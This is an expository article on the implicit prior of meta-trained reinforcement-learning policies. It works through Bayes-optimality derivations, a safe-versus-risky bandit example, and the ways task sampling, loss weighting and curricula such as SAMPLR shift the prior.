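# The Implicit Prior of a Meta-Trained Policy

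## What is the prior of a meta-trained policy?

A meta-trained policy is a decision rule that a machine-learning system learns by practising on many related tasks, with a memory that lets it work out from experience which task it currently faces. Building such policies is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, and meta-reinforcement learning when the tasks involve acting for reward. Training pushes the policy toward the behaviour that scores best on average over the training tasks. This behaviour is provably the same as that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who starts with certain probabilities over the possible tasks and revises them as evidence comes in. These starting probabilities are called a prior. The policy's prior is implicit because it results from training and nobody specifies it directly. It determines how much evidence the policy needs before it changes course and which possibilities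 it leaves unchecked.

### Slow learning and fast adaptation

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot chef. Every home kitchen has its own layout, and training a robot from scratch in each customer's home would take too long and could be dangerous. So the manufacturer trains one robot in many kitchens beforehand. The robot learns a procedure for exploring a new kitchen, such as opening every cabinet on arrival.

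Each kitchen is a task: one environment or data source, with hidden parameters that the policy must infer from experience. Meta-training means training one policy with memory on many tasks. At the start of each episode the training program draws a fresh task and does not reveal which one it drew. The policy interacts with that task for a set number of steps, the horizon, and then the program resets the memory. Everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode is its history. (Beck and colleagues call this whole stretch a trial and keep "episode" for shorter runs inside it. Other authors draw the task anew at the start of every episode, and the word has that sense from here on.)

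Learning happens at two speeds. The weights, the adjustable numbers in the neural network, change slowly over a great many episodes and stop changing when meta-training ends. The memory changes at every step. In RL², a standard method that Beck and colleagues describe, the memory is the internal state of a recurrent network, a vector of activations that passes from each step to the next and holds everything the system retains about the current task. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, a paper on using such networks to model human learning, that a finished network needs no further weight updates to draw an inference. One feeds in the observations and reads off the output. MAML, by contrast, learns good starting weights and then takes gradient steps on each new task. The argument that follows does not cover MAML, because Binz and colleagues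 regard learning the entire algorithm as the only kind of meta-learning they list that leads to Bayes-optimal learners.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the DeepMind report that works out the Bayesian argument for networks with memory, illustrates the role of a prior with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Nearly everyone would say 5 comes next, but a fourth-degree polynomial that produces the same four numbers gives 29. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the preference for 5 has to come from how plausible each rule was beforehand, which is its prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability that it would have produced the data, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. On Ortega and colleagues' account, a meta-trained network's prior comes from the statistics of its training tasks.

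### A predictor trained on log loss

The claim is simplest for prediction. Training draws a task θ with probability P(θ), and the task generates a sequence of symbols. At each step the network receives the history h and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. It is scored by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. This loss is zero if that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

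Fix one history h and look only at the training episodes that begin with it. They come from different tasks, and no longer in the original proportions, because a task that often generates h has a larger share among them. The share of task θ is

P(θ | h) = P(θ) P(h | θ) / P(h),

where P(h) is the sum of P(θ) P(h | θ) over all tasks. This is Bayes' rule, though nobody has computed a posterior. The training episodes simply fall into these proportions, and Ortega and colleagues accordingly describe the samples as Bayes-filtered. The next symbol x in these episodes therefore follows a mixture,

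P(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h),

with the sum over tasks. Statisticians call it the posterior predictive distribution: each task's forecast, weighted by the posterior probability of the task.

Suppose the network outputs some distribution q(x | h). Its average loss at this history is −Σ P(x | h) log q(x | h), which is the sum of the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution P(x | h) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(x | h) and q. The entropy does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals the posterior predictive distribution. The total training loss adds up these averages over all histories, each weighted by P(h). A network that can choose its output for each history separately minimises the sum by minimising every term with nonzero weight, so it outputs the posterior predictive distribution at every history that can occur.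 Binz and colleagues trace the result for a single prediction to a theorem that Aitchison published in 1975.

Take a coin. In every episode training draws a new one, whose chance of heads p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses the posterior density of p is proportional to p^k (1−p)^(n−k). The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of p under that density, a ratio of two standard integrals:

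∫ p^(k+1) (1−p)^(n−k) dp / ∫ p^k (1−p)^(n−k) dp = (k+1)/(n+2).

The ideal network gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head and 4/5 after three heads in a row. With different training coins, the probability after three heads would be different. If every training coin was fair, it would stay at 1/2. If half were fair and half were two-headed, the posterior probability of a two-headed coin would be 8/9 after three heads, and the ideal network would give heads a probability of 17/18 on the next toss.

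This takes little memory. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only eleven possible head counts, and when the coin's bias is drawn uniformly, the order of the tosses does not matter. Ortega and colleagues describe the ideal predictor as a small machine whose states are pairs of counts, heads so far and tails so far. The pair is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the history relevant to the forecast.

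For a predictor, the extra loss from a poorly chosen prior is also bounded. The mixture assigns any sequence at least P(θ) times the probability that the true task θ assigns it, so over a whole episode the ideal network's log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the task by at most log 1/P(θ). If the task made up one in a thousand training draws, the excess is at most about ten bits however long the sequence is, and the average excess per step shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. An actor has no such guarantee, because its actions determine what evidence it sees.

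### From predicting to acting

Let the policy now choose actions and collect rewards, and score it by its return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Write π(a | h) for the probability that policy π takes action a after history h. Its expected return over training is

J(π) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(h | θ, π) R(h),

where the outer sum runs over tasks, the inner one over complete histories, and R(h) is the total reward in h. The probability P(h | θ, π) is a product of two factors. One collects the policy's probabilities for the actions in h, and it does not contain θ, because the policy has no access to the identity of the task. The other collects the environment's probabilities for the observations and rewards in h, and it does not contain π.

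This factorisation does most of the work. In the posterior over tasks, the policy's factor is the same for every θ and cancels, so the posterior depends on what happened and not on which policy was acting. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, prove this in an appendix and put it to practical use: they train a network to estimate the posterior from recordings that earlier versions of the policy left behind. The factorisation also allows one to regroup the sum by history instead of by task. At a history h the policy's choice then enters through a single term,

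P(h | π) Σ π(a | h) Q(h, a),

with the sum over actions. Here Q(h, a) is the expected reward from taking a at h and then carrying on, averaged over tasks with the posterior P(θ | h) as weights.

We can find the best policy by working backward from the last step. There, Q(h, a) is the posterior expected reward of the action, and each history has its own term in the sum, so the best policy takes the action with the highest Q at each history. One step earlier, the value of an action is its posterior expected reward plus the value of the best final action after each possible response from the environment, weighted by the probability of that response. Repeating this back to the first step gives the whole policy. *ContraBAR* (2023), a paper on learning such policies, cites Bertsekas's 1995 textbook for the general method, which is dynamic programming run backward over every possible history. As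 in the prediction case, a history of probability zero contributes nothing to the sum, whatever the policy does there.

A policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior if it has the highest expected return when tasks are drawn from that prior. The meta-training objective is this expected return, with the training distribution P(θ) as the prior. Exploration needs no added curiosity bonus, because the policy found by the backward calculation explores whenever the result of an action would improve later choices by enough to make up for any reward lost by taking it.

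### One problem with a fixed hidden variable

Humplik and colleagues show that drawing a task and then acting in it is a single partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The full state consists of the visible situation and the identity of the task, which is drawn at random at the start and never changes. The agent observes the visible situation, and it must also observe its rewards because the reward function is part of what it does not know.

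Any problem of this type can be turned into an equivalent one with nothing hidden by replacing the unknown task with the agent's current posterior over tasks, usually called the belief. Beck and colleagues call the visible situation and the belief together a hyperstate. The reward for an action is its average under the belief, and each new observation updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a construction that *MAMBA* (2024) credits to a 2002 work by Duff. The starting belief in this process is the prior. Beck and colleagues note that maximising total reward in it "exactly corresponds" to the ordinary meta-training objective, as long as rewards count from the first step.

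Bayesian reinforcement learning is an older approach to the same problem. As *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) describes, it specifies the unknown parameters of the transitions and rewards and maintains an explicit belief over them. Planning over these beliefs is intractable in all but the simplest cases. Meta-training avoids this planning and requires only sample tasks, not an explicit formula for the prior.

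### A safe arm and a risky arm

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the training prior shapes a policy. An agent has two pulls and chooses between two arms on each. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in the good task and 0.2 in the bad task, and otherwise gives 0. A fraction w of training episodes use the good task, and the rest use the bad one.

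On the final pull, a risky pull is worth 0.8 times the posterior probability of the good task plus 0.2 times that of the bad one, which exceeds 0.5 when the good task is more likely than not. After a payout on the first pull, the posterior probability of the good task is 0.8w / (0.8w + 0.2(1−w)), which exceeds 0.5 when w is above 0.2. After a failure, it is 0.2w / (0.2w + 0.8(1−w)), which exceeds 0.5 only when w is above 0.8.

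The best first pull depends on the expected total over both pulls. Playing safe twice earns 1. The risky arm pays out with probability 0.2 + 0.6w, so pulling it twice regardless of the first result earns 0.4 + 1.2w in expectation. Another strategy is to try the risky arm once, then stay with it after a payout and switch to the safe arm after a failure. This earns 0.2 + 0.6w on the first pull. On the second, it earns 0.04 + 0.6w from the cases where the risky arm pays out twice and 0.5 times (0.8 − 0.6w) from the cases where it switches to the safe arm. The expected total over both pulls is 0.64 + 0.9w.

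| Policy | Expected total reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arm twice | 1 | w is below 0.4 |
| Risky arm, then leave after a failure | 0.64 + 0.9w | w is between 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Risky arm twice | 0.4 + 1.2w | w is above 0.8 |

No other policy is optimal at any w. Playing the safe arm first and the risky arm second earns 0.7 + 0.6w, which is less than playing the safe arm twice when w is below 0.5 and less than trying the risky arm first when w is above 0.2. Leaving the risky arm after a payout and staying after a failure earns 0.18 less, at every w, than staying after a payout and leaving after a failure.

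When w is between 0.4 and 0.5, the optimal policy pulls the risky arm first, although that pull has the lower expected payoff. At w = 0.4 the pull gives up 0.06 on average, and the chance to stay with the arm after a payout adds back exactly 0.06, so the threshold is 0.4. Below 0.4 the policy never pulls the risky arm. If such a policy is deployed where the good task is common, it will keep collecting 0.5 from the safe arm and never see evidence against its prior. Unlike the predictor, the actor therefore has no guarantee of seeing evidence that its prior is wrong.

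The thresholds depend on which rewards count in training as well as on the prior. Beck and colleagues describe a common variant in which reward counts only after an initial exploration period. If the first pull here did not count, trying the risky arm and acting on the result would be optimal for every w from 0.2 to 0.8.

Training on the same tasks with a different loss can also produce a different policy. Ortega and colleagues consider a network that learns, by log loss, to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. Ideally, this network picks each action with the posterior probability that the expert would pick it, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. At w = 0.5 it would start on the risky arm half the time and earn about 1.03 over the two pulls, compared with 1.09 for the Bayes-optimal policy. The prior is the same in both cases, but only the network trained on return is Bayes-optimal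 in the sense used here.

### What the argument assumes

Both derivations describe the exact optimum of the training objective, and Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that a trained network reaches this optimum. The network needs enough memory to distinguish histories that call for different answers, and enough capacity to compute the right output from that memory. The training procedure must also find the optimum from a finite number of sampled episodes. Binz and colleagues are not very worried about capacity, since wide enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), who tested trained networks for Bayes-optimality in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, add that nobody currently knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees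 the optimisation will succeed, and rely on the observation that similar procedures often end up close to Bayesian inference.

A shortfall in any of these can look like a different prior. Suppose a policy faces the two arms but cannot remember the result of its first pull. It cannot switch arms in response to a failure, so its best strategy is to pull the safe arm twice when w is below 0.5 and the risky arm twice when w is above 0.5. If it is trained at w = 0.6, it pulls the risky arm both times. An observer who assumed the policy was Bayes-optimal would conclude that its prior probability for the good task was above 0.8.

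### A prior without a stored belief

P(θ) is the policy's prior in the sense that the policy is optimal when tasks are drawn from P(θ). The network need not store a probability anywhere. For the two arms, the whole optimal policy is a short table that lists which arm to pull first, which to pull after a payout, and which to pull after a failure. The table does not contain w, and every w between 0.4 and 0.8 produces the same table.

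Ortega and colleagues accordingly say that these systems "behave as if they had a probabilistic model of the future". Some designs do store a belief. Humplik and colleagues' agent has a separate module that estimates the posterior. According to Beck and colleagues, the method introduced in *VariBAD* (2019) learns an approximate belief and feeds it to the policy. In such a system one could inspect the module, but the derivation holds equally for a plain recurrent network that maps histories to actions.

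Ortega and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the network's memory comes to track the task's sufficient statistics. Even if this holds exactly, those statistics are not the prior. Two ideal coin predictors can store the same counts of heads and tails and still give different probabilities for the next toss, because one was trained on coins of every bias equally often and the other mostly on coins close to fair. The prior is in the rule each predictor learned for turning counts into a forecast. After k heads in n tosses, the first predictor gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2), where the "+1" and the "+2" come from its prior.

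## How does the prior set by training differ from the distribution the designer intended?

The two coin predictors have different priors because they were trained on different coins. In practice a designer rarely trains on exactly the tasks the policy will meet, and three distributions over tasks can differ. The intended distribution gives the tasks the designer wants the policy to handle and their frequencies. The sampled distribution gives how often training actually drew each task. The effective prior is the sampled distribution multiplied by the weight the training loss gives each task, then normalised to sum to one.

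For the robot chef, the intended distribution is the kitchens of future customers, and the sampled distribution is the mix of kitchens the manufacturer built or simulated. If the manufacturer also counts every mistake in a restaurant kitchen twice, the effective prior gives restaurant kitchens more weight than their share of the training episodes. Exact meta-training produces the Bayes-optimal policy for the effective prior.

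### Finite and filtered task sets

Training often uses a fixed list of tasks. In *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, the learning algorithm trains on only M tasks drawn from the task distribution and is tested on a new draw. The exactly optimal policy for such a list is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives each listed task probability 1/M and every other task zero.

Even a list that contains every kind of task can have the wrong proportions. In the example with the safe arm and the risky arm, trying the risky arm is worthwhile only when the share w of good tasks is above 0.4. Suppose the designer intends w = 0.45 and draws a list of 20 tasks at random. There is about a 25% chance that the list has seven or fewer good tasks, in which case training on it produces a policy that never tries the risky arm. With a list of 200 tasks, the chance of falling below the threshold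 drops to about 7%.

A designer can also change the training distribution deliberately by removing tasks, which leaves the intended distribution conditional on passing the filter. Suppose the tasks are mazes and the designer removes those with no route to the goal. The resulting policy will treat a long, fruitless search as evidence that the goal is in the unexplored part of the maze, never that no route exists. If a tenth of the mazes in the intended distribution have no route, the policy will give up on them too late or never. By contrast, discarding episodes that end in a crash in effect changes the reward for crashing, because whether an episode ends that way depends partly on the policy's actions.

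*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports a small experiment on such gaps, in which a policy learns to navigate in two dimensions. Meta-training on a uniform distribution of tasks consistently gave the best results. The policy overfitted to its training tasks when they did not cover the target tasks, and it struggled in underrepresented regions when they covered everything but in heavily biased proportions. The method adapts by gradient steps, so the Bayesian argument does not apply to it, and the policy may have struggled in those regions simply because it had little training there.

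### Simulator errors

A simulator can draw tasks in the right proportions and still model each task incorrectly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the starting states, transitions, rewards and observations, and builds an example of each in a grid world. In the transition example, previously stationary obstacles begin to move one cell per step. In the observation example, the agent's view shifts by one cell along both axes.

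If obstacles move in reality but stand still in every simulated task, the real task has probability zero under the sampled distribution, and no reweighting of the simulated tasks can raise it. To address this, a designer can use domain randomisation, varying features such as friction or layout from episode to episode in the hope that the real values fall within the range. The randomisation then becomes the prior. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on automated curricula, Jiang (2023) objects that domain randomisation "requires making arbitrary distributional assumptions". A designer may pick a range of friction values for convenience, but that range will determine how early the policy brakes on a surface it has not yet tested.

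### Loss weights as prior weights

Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on task θ, p(θ) for the sampled frequency of the task, and k(θ) for a positive weight that the training program applies to the task's loss. The weighted objective is

Σ p(θ) k(θ) V(π, θ) = Z Σ [p(θ) k(θ) / Z] V(π, θ), where Z = Σ p(θ) k(θ).

Z is positive and does not depend on π, so whichever policy maximises the left side also maximises expected return under the prior p(θ)k(θ)/Z.

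Suppose training draws the good task in 30% of episodes, so w = 0.3, and the loss counts those episodes three times. The effective w is 0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. This lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the optimal policy tries the risky arm first and leaves after a failure. At the actual sampling frequencies, this policy earns 0.91 per episode, while playing safe twice would earn 1. The exploration would therefore look like a mistake to someone who knew only the sampling frequencies, although it is optimal under the weighted loss.

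The agent must not observe the weight. If the training program tripled the rewards the agent receives in the good task, one pull of the safe arm would give a reward of 1.5 there and 0.5 in the bad task, so the agent could identify the task from that pull.

Subtracting a baseline b(θ) from each task's return does not change the optimal policy. The objective becomes Σ p(θ) V(π, θ) − Σ p(θ) b(θ), and the second sum is the same for every policy. Minimizing expected regret, the shortfall from the best possible return on each task, therefore gives the same optimum as maximizing expected return, as long as the sampling frequencies stay fixed.

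Dividing each task's return by a scale s(θ) changes the optimum, because it weights the task by 1/s(θ). In the two-armed problem, a player who knew the task would earn 1.6 in the good task and 1 in the bad one. Dividing by these best returns to put the tasks on a common scale lowers the effective w from 0.5 to 0.3125/0.8125, or about 0.385. This is below the threshold of 0.4, so the normalised objective produces a policy that never explores, although exploring would have earned 1.09 per episode instead of 1.

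Unequal return scales are common when one policy trains on many kinds of tasks. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) tested their effect on five video games from the Procgen suite. They multiplied the rewards of the easiest game, Coinrun, by 100 and divided those of Climber, which took up the most time steps, by 10. Agents with the standard losses recovered most of their performance in Coinrun but failed to improve in the other four games.

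This result shows that large returns can dominate training, probably without changing the Bayes-optimal policy. Procgen games look different from one another, so an exactly optimal policy would play each game as well as possible whatever the weights. Performance suffered during optimisation because the large errors from one game drowned out the learning signal from the rest.

Earlier methods address this by normalising each task's returns by that task's own scale, which requires knowing the task's label during training. Grigsby and colleagues avoid labels by turning the losses into classification losses, whose size depends little on the scale of the returns, and their agent suffered far less from the rescaling. But the policy update still ranks actions by their estimated value, so a task with larger rewards can dominate that estimate when the history doesn't identify the task.

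The prior also depends on whether training is balanced by steps or by episodes. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) describes an equal interaction budget for every task as the standard practice. If one task's episodes last 100 steps and another's last 1,000, equal step budgets give the short task ten times as many episodes. A policy that cannot tell the two apart at the start will then begin each episode with ten-to-one odds in favor of the short task.

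### Changes of horizon and discount

Some training choices change the policy without changing the prior. At w = 0.45, the optimal policy explores if it has two pulls but plays safe if it has only one, because the threshold for a single pull is 0.5. A discount γ multiplies the reward of the second pull and makes the threshold (0.3 + 0.06γ)/(0.6 + 0.3γ), which is 0.44 when γ is one half. The prior is 0.45 in all these cases, and only the amount the agent can gain from information changes.

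Leaving the first pull unscored also changes the thresholds but not the prior. Inferring a prior from behaviour therefore requires knowing the horizon, the discount and the scoring rule. An observer who saw the single-pull policy play safe and assumed it had trained for two pulls would wrongly conclude that w was below 0.4.

Training can change the interaction horizon and the tasks together. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the horizon during training. The paper's convergence analysis assumes a fixed task distribution, and the paper says the method's estimate may lag if a curriculum shifts the tasks at the same time.

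### Curricula and the icy road

A curriculum presents tasks in an order that helps learning. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher chooses each training environment, or level, based on how well the learning agent, called the student, is doing. A widely used criterion is regret, which *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) defines as the return of the best policy for that level minus the student's return. The best policy is generally unknown, so the teacher has to estimate regret. One method, robust prioritised level replay (robust PLR), stores the levels with the highest estimates. In some episodes it trains the student on a stored level, and in the rest it scores a new level without training the student on it.

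Every such method deliberately moves the sampled distribution away from the intended one. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the result curriculum-induced covariate shift and explain it with a self-driving car. Ice is rare on the roads the car will use, and hard to spot in advance. A sensible teacher shows the car many icy roads because it needs the practice. The car learns to handle ice, but it also learns a prior that overstates how common ice is, so it drives too slowly in fair weather.

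Formally, write P for the curriculum's distribution over tasks, once it has settled, and P̄ for the intended one. After a history h, the value of a policy under the intended distribution is proportional to

Σ P̄(θ) P(h | θ) V(π | h, θ),

where V(π | h, θ) is the expected return from h onward in task θ. The value under the curriculum is the same sum with P in place of P̄. Jiang and colleagues call the shift problematic if, at some history, the policy that maximises one sum differs from the policy that maximises the other.

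Suppose only one task θ* could have produced h. Then P(h | θ) is zero for every other task, and the sum has a single term, P̄(θ*) P(h | θ*) V(π | h, θ*). Replacing P̄ with P multiplies every policy's value by the same positive factor, so the best policy is the same. This requires P and P̄ to have the same support. If the curriculum never draws θ*, the student never trains on the histories that only θ* produces, so training doesn't determine what it does after them.

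The shift can be harmful only through aleatoric parameters, which are the hidden parameters that a history does not determine. They may stay undetermined because the environment is random or because finding their values would sacrifice too much reward. If a parameter is undetermined at the start of an episode but determined later, the shift affects the early decisions, including whether to look for its value at all. In the two-arm example, no history ever determines the task, because both tasks can produce payouts and failures.

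An open parameter does no harm when one policy is best on every task. *SPADE* (2026), which sets an agent that designs environments against an agent that solves them, makes assumptions that guarantee such a policy exists. Any distribution of environments paired with that policy is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The prior then does not affect the policy's behaviour. In the icy road example, no single policy is best on every task, because driving fast is best on a clear road, driving slowly is best on ice, and the car cannot tell which road it is on.

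### Correcting the shift with SAMPLR

The simplest fix is to draw the aleatoric parameters from the intended distribution and let the teacher control everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It makes the car optimal on average, but the teacher can no longer choose ice, so the car gets little training on it.

Another option is to weight each episode by the importance weight P̄(θ)/P(θ). By the identity for loss weights, this restores the intended distribution as the effective prior, but it also undoes much of the curriculum's emphasis on icy roads. Sample-matched PLR (SAMPLR) keeps that emphasis and corrects what the agent learns from each moment of experience.

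1. The teacher picks a level by estimated regret, as in robust PLR, and the agent starts to drive on it.
2. At each step, a belief model takes the intended distribution as its prior and updates it on everything the agent has seen so far in the episode. This gives the intended posterior over the hidden parameters.
3. The program draws hidden parameters from this posterior and constructs a state that is consistent with them and with the history.
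4. The agent chooses an action, and a simulator computes the reward and the next state under the drawn parameters. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
5. The learning update and the regret score both use the fictitious reward and next state in place of the real ones.

Each history occurs as often as it does under the curriculum, but what follows it has the intended probabilities. A history's frequency affects how much the agent practices there, but the best action depends only on what follows. Jiang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this objective is Bayes-optimal for the intended distribution at every history the curriculum reaches.

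The car still benefits from the icy levels. After it has slid on several patches of ice, the intended posterior also predicts a lot more ice, and the fictitious transitions include it, so the car learns to be careful in that situation.

They prove a stronger result for when the teacher and the student are close to equilibrium. Under SAMPLR, the loss is then at most ε on every level in the intended distribution, however rare. Training directly on the intended distribution to within ε of the optimum limits only the average loss, so a level that makes up one draw in a thousand could have a loss as large as 1,000ε.

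The method assumes that the designer can reset the simulator to any chosen state, which most simulators allow. It also assumes that the designer knows the intended distribution of the hidden parameters or can estimate it from samples. The second assumption is harder to meet because the designer needs actual probabilities. These can be worked out from the rules in a game of chance, but for ice on real roads someone has to collect data.

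### Two experiments

In the first test, an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and in the last room eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing reveals which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple is correct with probability q = 0.7, so always choosing the apple has an expected reward of 2.1, and always choosing the banana has an expected reward of 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice only when q exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77, so a small shift in the curriculum is enough to reverse the decision.

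After 200 million steps, agents trained by domain randomisation reached a mean return of around 1.0, because they rarely mastered the rooms. Robust PLR did worst because its teacher kept switching which fruit was correct to keep regret high, and the student never settled on either. When q was held at 0.7 and the teacher controlled the number of rooms, the agent learned to choose the banana whenever it reached the end. The fruit affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR and naive grounding are the same method here. This method's advantage over robust PLR shrank when Jiang and colleagues moved q further from 10/13, to 0.5 and 0.3, as expected from the threshold.

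The second test is a racing game with invisible black ice on which the car can neither brake nor accelerate. Each stretch of track is icy with probability q, which is drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%. After N₊ icy stretches and N₋ clear ones, the posterior is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋). If four of the first ten stretches are icy, the expected share of ice on the track ahead is 5/26, or about 19%. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for five million steps and tested them on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

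| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| q = 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| q = 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| q = 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| q = 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

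On the intended distribution, the uncorrected curriculum scores about 75 points lower than the same method with naive grounding. SAMPLR recovers the loss and also does better than naive grounding on very icy tracks. Under the intended distribution, q exceeds 0.4 on only about one track in 2,000, so agents trained without a curriculum over ice hardly ever practise for such conditions. Naive grounding and SAMPLR have the same optimum, so SAMPLR's lead reflects better training at rare histories, not a different prior.

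The shift also ran in the opposite direction from the one in the icy-road story, so a designer cannot always predict which way a curriculum will move the prior. Robust PLR showed its agents less ice than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher chose ice-free tracks more often because they yield higher returns, and estimated regret grows with returns.

The experiment used an exact posterior and a second simulator with the same physics as the first, so it tested the correction itself but not how well SAMPLR works with a belief model learned from data.

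### A curriculum that never settles

The formal condition for a harmful shift refers to the distribution the curriculum reaches at equilibrium, which can be calculated for the two arms. Playing safe twice has a regret of 0.6 in the good task and 0 in the bad one. Trying the risky arm and leaving after a failure has a regret of 0.06 in the good task and 0.36 in the bad one. The student minimises its worst-case regret by exploring in two thirds of episodes and playing safe in the rest, which gives a regret of 0.24 in either task. The teacher's equilibrium distribution has w = 0.4, where the student is indifferent between the two strategies. This value depends only on the payoffs, so it would be 0.4 whether the designer intended w = 0.1 or w = 0.9.

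The student and teacher may never reach that point. If the student plays safe, regret is highest in the good task, and a teacher that always picks the task with the highest regret will train only on that one. The student then learns to pull the risky arm twice. This makes regret highest in the bad task, so the teacher switches to it until the student plays safe again. If the phases are equally long, the average w over training is 0.5, for which the best policy is to try the risky arm once and react to the result. The student never learns that policy, because each phase has only one kind of task and the student has nothing to find out. Its final behaviour depends on when training stops.

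Jiang's thesis stresses that the guarantees for methods like robust PLR hold at equilibrium, and that no theorem shows training will reach it. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied training over billions of steps in Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics puzzles. They write the curriculum as a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, …, one for each round of training, each depending on the previous distribution and the student's record so far. Two students under the same teaching rule can therefore end up with different training distributions.

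They showed this by keeping PLR's replay rule fixed and changing only the student, limiting the size of its weights and using a different loss for its value estimates. The modified student solved more levels, and the replayed levels had lower priority scores and shorter episodes. In the most complex configuration, the rule kept giving high priority to levels that the unmodified student seldom solved and could learn little from at that stage.

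If training maximised the sum of the returns from every round, the effective prior would be the average of the distributions p₁, p₂, …, by the same identity as for loss weights. A network updated round by round does not maximise this sum, because later rounds can overwrite what it learned in earlier ones. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained agents on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, the unmodified student lost much of the skill it had gained in the middle stage, while the modified one kept more of it. Each round's weight in the effective prior therefore depends on how fast the network forgets, which no designer chooses directly.

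These results come from one benchmark and one learning algorithm, but the difficulty applies to any curriculum whose task distribution keeps changing during training. Even a complete log of the tasks, which would show the sampled distribution at every moment of training, would not determine a single prior for the finished policy.

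## Does the trained network learn that prior?

Even when the sampled distribution stays fixed throughout training, the effective prior describes only the exact optimum of the training objective, which a real network may not reach. The network's learned prior is the prior under which its behavior would be Bayes-optimal, if such a prior exists. To check whether the learned prior matches the effective one, researchers train networks on problems small enough that they can compute the ideal answer, then compare the network's answers with it.

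### Fourteen problems with known answers

Mikulik and colleagues ran this comparison on 14 families of tasks. In ten of them, the network received a sequence and predicted the next observation, which was a coin toss, one of three symbols, or a number from an exponential or Gaussian distribution. In the other four, it played a two-armed bandit for reward, with a discount of 0.95 per step. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The tasks were drawn from a known continuous distribution, so the sampled distribution matched the intended one. The networks were small LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, trained for 10 million steps on each prediction family and 100 million on each bandit family.

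For prediction tasks, the researchers measured how far a network was from the ideal agent by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their forecasts, summed over the steps of an episode and averaged over 500 episodes. Bandits often have several equally good policies, so for those tasks they compared expected total reward, which ignores differences in behaviour that don't affect reward. In both kinds of task, the trained networks came very close to the ideal agent. Ten training runs from different random starting weights produced nearly the same behaviour.

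The prediction test can detect a wrong prior, mainly in the first few steps. In one coin family the chance of heads follows a Beta(1, 5) distribution, so the ideal first forecast is its mean, 1/6. A network that had wrongly learned to treat every bias as equally likely would forecast 1/2, for a divergence of about 0.24 (using natural logarithms). By the twentieth toss, after three heads in nineteen, the two forecasts would be 0.16 and 0.19, and the divergence only 0.003. The bandit test is weaker because different priors can share an optimal policy, as they do for the safe arm and the risky arm, and a perfect score then doesn't show which prior the network learned.

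Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM's memory works like the ideal agent's. They treated both agents as state machines, which at each step take an input, produce an output that depends on the current state, and move to a new state. Machine A simulates machine B if each state of B can be matched to a state of A so that matching states give the same outputs and the same inputs keep the two machines in matching states. Because the LSTM's states are continuous, they trained a small neural network on 500 episodes to find the best matching and measured its errors on another 500.

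The ideal machine simulated the LSTM well, but the reverse was not always true, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the ideal machine in the same state, two heads and one tail, but may put the LSTM in two different states. The assignment can match the ideal state to only one of them. Matching states also proves little without matching outputs, because untrained LSTMs often did about as well on the state measure. A random recurrent network tends to give every history its own memory state, and a flexible enough map can recover the counts from that state.

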